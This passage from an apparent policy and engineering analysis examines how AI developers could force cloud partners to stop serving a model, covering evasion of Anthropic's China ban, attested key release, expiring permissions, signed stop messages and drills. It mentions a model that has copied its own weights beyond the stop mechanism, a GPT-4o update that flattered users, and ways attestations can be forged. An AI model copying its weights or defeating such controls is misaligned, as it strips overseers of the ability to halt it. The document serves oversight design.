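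The rule thus binds the cloud's customers, but that doesn't settle what the cloud company has to do to find those who break it. Bedrock now enables models automatically, but AWS says customers must still submit a form before first using Anthropic's models, unlike most others in its catalogue. The form provides an opportunity to screen customers, but a subsidiary's form may not reveal who owns the parent company, and ownership can change after approval.

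Ten months after the ban, the Financial Times found that Chinese companies were still using Claude, and Free Press Journal relayed their main methods. Ant Financial gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers who bought personal subscriptions and used them through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Other companies went through foreign subsidiaries that had accounts on cloud platforms, including Azure. These methods broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly not American or Chinese law.

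The Azure route is the most informative of these. Anthropic itself runs Claude in Microsoft's Foundry, so if the companies reached Claude there, Anthropic could have refused all their requests, but it evidently didn't know which requests were theirs. Microsoft signs up the customers and may know much more about who owns them.

Anthropic says it works with its partners to identify and ban such accounts. It has looked for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and has targeted "transfer stations", services that relay requests from China through Claude accounts abroad. Its programming tool, Claude Code, also contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese lab, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. An Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, called this an experiment from March and said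 stronger safeguards had replaced it.

These leaks are little guide to how a stop for everyone would work. A virtual private network doesn't help if the operator blocks users in every country, and a transfer station stops working when the accounts it relies on lose access. The leaks do support Anthropic's decision in June to cut off Americans too. It hadn't found every Chinese-owned company in ten months, so it could not have found every foreign user in an evening.

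In a later emergency, a developer might still want to stop a model selectively, either to let hospitals keep it while everyone else loses it or to cut off one group of attackers. When a commercial ban misses a few accounts, the developer can close them the following week, but one missed account may be enough to cause the harm if the model helps people break into computer networks. The developer would do better to refuse everyone and then readmit customers it has checked, which is how Mythos 5 returned to a set of American organizations.

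Withdrawing a model does not undo what customers have already taken from it. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. Those models have separate weights on other companies' machines, so they would keep running even if every cloud platform dropped Claude.

### OpenAI's models have two homes

In its best-known reversal, in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT within days because the update had made the chatbot flatter users excessively. This shows that OpenAI can quickly replace a model's current version on a service it runs itself. The episode would be evidence about coordination only if Microsoft had been serving the same update on Azure. Azure customers can choose from separately released versions, which a change to ChatGPT need not alter.

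OpenAI may be unable to make Microsoft withdraw a model, so it is useful to compare the dates on which the same urgent change reached ChatGPT and Azure. Those dates would show more about how the two companies work together than their joint announcements do.

GitHub (2026) reported that a configuration error during a model update broke Copilot's chat features on 13 January 2026, with a failure rate that averaged 18% and peaked at 100%. GitHub reversed the change by 10:11 UTC, after 46 minutes, but full recovery took until 10:46 because OpenAI, a supplier, was also having problems.

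GitHub's own error stopped every request for a time, whereas the published failure rates for Fable 5 were all far below 100%. A reseller can evidently cut off its own users completely with one change to its settings. A problem at OpenAI then held up Copilot for another 35 minutes, so Copilot depended on OpenAI for at least part of its service.

That dependence may not be enough to let OpenAI remove a model from Copilot. GitHub lists both OpenAI and GitHub's own Azure infrastructure as hosts for the GPT models. If OpenAI stopped serving GitHub's requests, GitHub might be able to send them all to Azure. Microsoft owns GitHub and Azure, so OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft to stop both hosting and reselling the model.

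## Designs that would let a developer enforce a stop

A developer could rely less on its partners' consent by giving them only encrypted copies of a model and keeping control of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes most of what this would require. The paper is about how to run a model on another company's servers without letting that company read the weights, but the same design would also give the developer some control over whether the model runs.

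### From an encrypted file to a running model

Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or on its way across a network, but a computer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Confidential computing uses hardware to protect the decrypted weights. The processor sets aside memory that no other program on the machine can read, not even the operating system. Running a model inside such memory is called confidential inference.

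Attested key release determines which machines get the key. For Claude on a partner's cloud, it would work like this:

1. Anthropic encrypts the weights and gives the cloud company the encrypted file, which can sit in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The cloud company starts a loading program in protected memory. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program, which would change if anyone altered the code.
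3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which never leaves protected memory, can decrypt it. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key. This statement is the attestation.
4. Anthropic's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it back.
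5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The key service handles keys and attestations but never receives customers' prompts. A developer could therefore have this kind of control on Bedrock without getting the customer data that AWS withholds from the developer.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the developer and the cloud provider both be able to read the loading program's source code, and that each compile it separately to check that the results match. The developer therefore couldn't hide an off switch in the program, because a provider such as AWS would see it before agreeing to run the program.

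### Withholding the key only blocks new starts

If Anthropic withdraws a model and its key service stops giving out the key, machines that start up afterward can't decrypt the weights. But machines that are already running have the decrypted weights in memory and don't need the key again, so they keep answering requests until somebody restarts them.

Large services start and stop machines all the time, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* points out, so the model would gradually lose capacity. If each machine restarted at random, on average once every ten days (an invented figure), the share still serving the model after $t$ days would be $e^{-t/10}$, or about 90% after one day, 50% after a week and 5% after a month. A cloud company that wanted to keep the model could delay restarts.

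Withholding the key works much better against stored copies. If the developer destroys every copy of the key, the encrypted files become useless, including backups that the partner has forgotten about. This comes close to deleting every copy, and the developer doesn't have to trust the partner to do it. But a thief could keep an encrypted file for years in the hope of breaking the encryption.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype for running safety tests on secret models. The prototype ties the model to one machine even more tightly. The protected machine creates its own private key when it starts, and the developer encrypts the model so that only that key can decrypt it. The machine loses the key when it shuts down and can no longer read the file.

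### Permission that runs out

To stop a copy that is already running, the developer needs the loading program to depend on a permission that expires after a fixed time. The program would have to renew the permission or stop serving the model. If a cloud company removed this rule, the program's fingerprint would change, and the altered program wouldn't get the key.

Permission that expires unless the developer renews it is more reliable than a remote "stop" command because the cloud company runs the software that carries messages to and from protected memory. The company could block a stop command and keep the model running, but blocking a renewal would only make the model stop sooner.

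If a permission lasts $L$ hours and running work takes $D$ hours to end, the longest wait after the developer stops renewing is

$$T_{\text{longest}} = L + D$$

The worst case is a machine that renewed just before the developer's decision. The partner can still stop the model earlier if it agrees to. In terms of the formula for a simultaneous stop,

$$T_i \le \min(n_i + d_i + s_i + r_i,\; L + D)$$

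so even a partner that never agrees can't make the wait longer than $L + D$.

The drawback is that normal service now depends on the key service. If the key service fails for longer than a machine's permission has left, that machine stops too. Renewing early reduces this risk. The table assumes that every machine renews halfway through its permission, so it always has at least half the time left when a failure begins. It also assumes that running work takes two hours to end.

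| Permission lasts | Longest wait for a stop | Key service failure that every machine survives | Failure after which every permission has expired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 26 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 168 hours | 170 hours | 84 hours | 168 hours |

If a key service failed completely for four and a half hours, about as long as Fable 5's trouble in Copilot on 16 July, customers on one-hour permissions would lose service for at least three and a half hours. Customers on 24-hour permissions would notice nothing.

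A week is too long for almost any emergency. Even the court order in the earlier invented example took only about 51 hours. A day seems a reasonable default. One hour may be worth the risk of outages for a model that could help people attack hospitals. The extra traffic is no obstacle, since 10,000 machines each renewing every half hour would send fewer than six requests a second.

The developer could also shorten permissions when it receives a worrying report, before it has decided whether to stop the model. If each new permission replaced the old one, machines on 24-hour permissions would all move to one-hour permissions within 12 hours. The developer could then investigate while the service kept running, and stop it quickly if the report proved correct.

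Machines need a clock that the cloud company can't slow down, or the company could make an hour on the clock last a day. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) addresses a similar problem in a design for licensing chips, and suggests counting the chip's clock cycles and comparing several hardware clocks to detect tampering.

In one design, a regulator would sign a licence allowing a chip to do a set amount of work. The chip would record how much it had done and halt when it reached the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds the option of letting the chip continue at reduced capacity instead of halting. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that governments use such licences as a "pause button" for AI development.

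Chip licences are a poor way for a developer to stop a model. A computing allowance that lasts 24 hours at full speed lasts ten days on a chip that is 90% idle, so a lightly used server could keep a dangerous model available for over a week. The licence also covers the whole chip, so when it ran out, the partner would lose every other model on that chip.

### Where the developer keeps the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places to run the key service and compare how well each protects against theft. The choice also determines whether the developer can force a stop.

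| Place | Main advantage | Effect on a stop |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account on the partner's cloud | Easiest to set up | The cloud company runs the key service, so it could bypass the developer's refusal |
| A machine the developer controls | The partner can't change the rules | The developer can refuse the key |
| Inside the partner's protected machine | The key never leaves protected memory | The developer can't refuse the key unless the program also needs outside permission |

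Their paper notes that the highest security levels in a RAND report on protecting weights effectively require the key service to be inside protected memory. This placement protects the key best from thieves, but it is the worst one for a developer that wants to withhold the key. Expiring permission avoids this conflict because a permission doesn't have to contain the key. It can be a short signed message from a separate service that the developer runs.

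Separating the two services would also let a developer follow the paper's suggestion to keep the key service offline for risky models except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. The permission service would have to stay online, but a hacker who broke into it wouldn't find the key there. Each cloud should have its own key. The paper recommends limiting how many copies one key protects, to reduce the damage if that key leaks, and separate keys would also let a developer cut off one cloud without disturbing the others.

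### Products, tests and prototypes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists protection features already available in AMD and Intel processors and in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. According to the paper, inference is easier to protect than training, because engineers need to inspect a model while training it.

Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers in someone else's data center while managing the software themselves. Google Cloud is extending support to machines with Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave also support Nvidia's confidential computing. This product is the closest match to what Anthropic or OpenAI would need, but it protects the model and doesn't by itself let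 the developer issue permissions that expire.

Protection slows inference only a little. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on the H100, which shrank as the chip handled longer inputs and more requests at once. On ordinary Intel processors, throughput fell by less than 10% and responses took up to 20% longer. These tests used Llama 2 models with at most 70 billion parameters. Today's largest models have up to a few trillion parameters and need many chips, so their slowdown could differ.

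The first products with these features mostly protect customers' data. In September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to its existing Model Vault service so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read what customers send (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). OpenAI announced in November that it was testing private inference (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. If they do, they will have built much of what a developer needs to enforce a stop, though for other reasons.

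The published design that comes closest to an enforceable stop is the Weight Custody Manifest, which the security company OPAQUE released in September 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, a machine must keep renewing its authorization, and if the authorization lapses, it must stop serving the model and wipe the key. Running work wouldn't get extra time to finish, so $D$ would be close to zero. The program must also erase the decrypted weights, which would still be in memory after the key is wiped. Siddique warns that a change of status in the software doesn't prove that anything has left memory.

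This standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The public demonstration runs as an ordinary program with made-up attestations and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, it released the key to an approved program and refused a modified one. Its 91 automated checks test the logic of the rules but do not verify a real AI chip.

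*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a similar design for personal devices, in which licensed weights run only on the device they were sold for. No cloud company appears to have publicly described serving Claude or GPT with a key that the developer can withhold or a permission that expires.

### The partner still owns the machines

These designs can't help with a model that the partner can already decrypt, such as the current Claude models on Bedrock. Expiring permission would have to start with a future model, which Anthropic would deliver only in encrypted form. One unencrypted backup would defeat the arrangement. OpenAI may not be free to make this change on Azure, because Microsoft could argue that its licence entitles it to a usable copy.

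The developer also has to trust the hardware that signs the attestation. Nvidia is independent of the cloud companies, but Google designs its own TPUs, and AWS designs both its Trainium chips and the Nitro system, which isolates customers' machines. An attestation from AWS's hardware would be worth less to a developer that wanted protection against AWS itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that outsiders can hardly verify a provider's access controls, though they note that an independent firm has reviewed AWS's.

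Some chips also lack the necessary features. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Google's TPUs, which run part of Claude's service, don't yet support confidential computing. A developer that required protected memory everywhere might have to give up some computing capacity at a time when more is hard to get.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected memory. Some attacks exploit flaws in the surrounding software, some infer secrets from timing or other side effects of a computation, and some require physical access to the machine. A cloud company has unlimited physical access to its own servers. Pogorelec explains that if an attacker extracts the key a chip uses to sign attestations, the key service can't distinguish a forged attestation from a real one.

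A large cloud company is still unlikely to attack its own servers to keep selling a model. It can ignore an email or spend a week debating a contract's meaning and still claim to have acted in good faith. Breaking into protected memory would take planning by skilled engineers and would be hard to defend in court. Expiring permission should therefore work well against a slow or hesitant partner, but much less well against a hostile government that seizes a data center.

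This design is also weak against a model that has already copied its own weights elsewhere. The copy would run without the loading program that requests permission, and nothing would make it stop when the permitted time ran out.

Protected hardware doesn't make the rest of a company's systems secure. In November 2026 the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected inference, according to Miller. The case involved very few companies and leaked prompts rather than weights, but a developer should still inspect the systems around the protected memory.

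### One service that could stop every cloud

A permission service that covers every cloud would make a simultaneous stop easy, but an accident or a hacker could also cause one. Today a fault at Anthropic needn't affect Bedrock. If permissions expired after an hour, a bad software update at Anthropic could take Claude down on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry in the same hour, and customers who had paid for a second cloud as a backup would lose both.

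The developer could run three permission services in different places and let a model keep running if any two approve. If each service were down 0.1% of the time, a single one would be unavailable for almost nine hours a year. Two or more of the three would be down at once for only about 95 seconds a year, provided the failures were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent if all three services ran the same software, so the services should at least install updates on different days.

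Using three services also prevents a hacker who takes over one from overriding the other two, whether to stop the model or to keep it running. A government that could give orders to the developer would still control all three, unless the developer let independent organizations in other countries run some of them. The developer would then need those organizations' agreement to stop its own model, which would bring back some of the delay the design was meant to remove.

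Cloud companies would have good reasons to object. They would be promising customers a reliable service while depending on a smaller company's key-management service, and they could reasonably ask the developer to pay for any outage it caused. They might also fear that the developer would cut them off during a dispute over prices. A contract could limit the switch to safety emergencies and legal orders, with heavy damages for misuse, but the software couldn't detect why the developer had used it.

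Customers such as the Pentagon, or the German companies wary of Claude on Azure, would object too. The developer could truthfully tell them that the key service never receives their data, but it would have to admit that it could use the key service to stop their access to the model.

### Signed stop messages

A developer can avoid most of this engineering by running the service itself, as Anthropic does for the Fable and Mythos models on Foundry. If customers insist that the cloud company run it, the developer and the cloud company can at least agree in advance on a signed stop message.

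The developer would sign the stop message with a private key, and the partner would check it with the matching public key, so night staff could verify who sent it. The message should list every name under which customers can call the model and state the level of stop the developer wants. It should also carry a serial number and an expiry time, so that nobody can shut the model down again by resending an old message. The contract would give the partner a fixed time to respond. AWS could probably connect such messages to the controls that already block customers with the wrong data retention settings from using Fable 5.

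In the invented example with four channels, an advance agreement that let Cloud C decide in 15 minutes cut its time from 435 minutes to 210. A signed message that arrived in one minute instead of 30 would cut that to 181. The table also covers expiring permissions, assuming the same two hours to end running work and the same 48-hour wait for a court order if Cloud C refuses.

| Arrangement | Cloud C cooperates | Cloud C refuses |
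|---|---|---|
| None | 7 h 15 min | About 51 h |
| Signed stop message | 3 h 1 min | About 51 h |
| One-hour permission | At most 3 h | At most 3 h |
| 24-hour permission | 7 h 15 min | At most 26 h |
| Signed stop message and 24-hour permission | 3 h 1 min | At most 26 h |

With a willing partner, the signed message is almost as fast as one-hour permissions and doesn't add the risk that a broken key service takes down a healthy model. With an unwilling partner, it gives the developer only a clear record of when the partner received the demand. Combining the message with a 24-hour permission looks like the best choice for most models, because the message works quickly in the likely case that the partner cooperates, and the permission limits the damage if the partner refuses.

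### Approval by two parties

Requiring two approvals protects against a mistake or a rogue employee. A developer that wants to enforce a stop should accept only a rule that requires both companies to approve running the model, because either company can then stop it. If stopping the model required both approvals, either company could keep it running.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a prototype of the first kind for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customize a model. The adapter's owner and the customer each check the protected machine before the owner releases a key and the customer sends any data. If either refuses, the computation can't go ahead. A similar arrangement could cover customized versions of Claude on Bedrock, with Anthropic holding the key to the base model and the customer holding the key to its own changes.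 Anthropic could then stop the customized version without being able to read the customer's changes. The prototype runs on an ordinary processor, so it would need a lot of work before it could handle a model of Claude's size.

The developer should also require two of its own staff to sign any stop message, so that a hacker would need to steal two people's credentials to shut down the service. If the second signature took ten minutes, it would add little to a stop that takes three hours.

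### Joint drills

Developers and cloud companies can rehearse a stop without cutting anyone off. They could put a small test model on every channel, send it artificial traffic and then withdraw it without warning on a weekend night. A program in each region would send a request every minute, as Willison's script did on 12 June, and record the last answer. The test should include a long-running agent and an unfinished batch job, and at least one reseller should take part.

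The measured results would replace the invented numbers in the stop formula. The companies could then see, for example, whether a slow stop came from an unanswered phone call or from a block that took an hour to reach Stockholm, and fix the larger delay first.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If every drill has the same chance of failing, ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level. Thirty successes in a row would lower that upper limit to about 10%, but would take two and a half years of monthly drills.

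Withdrawing a test model is also easier to approve than withdrawing one that earns money. The companies could practise the harder decision separately, by giving the partner's night staff an ambiguous report about a popular model and timing how long they take to decide.
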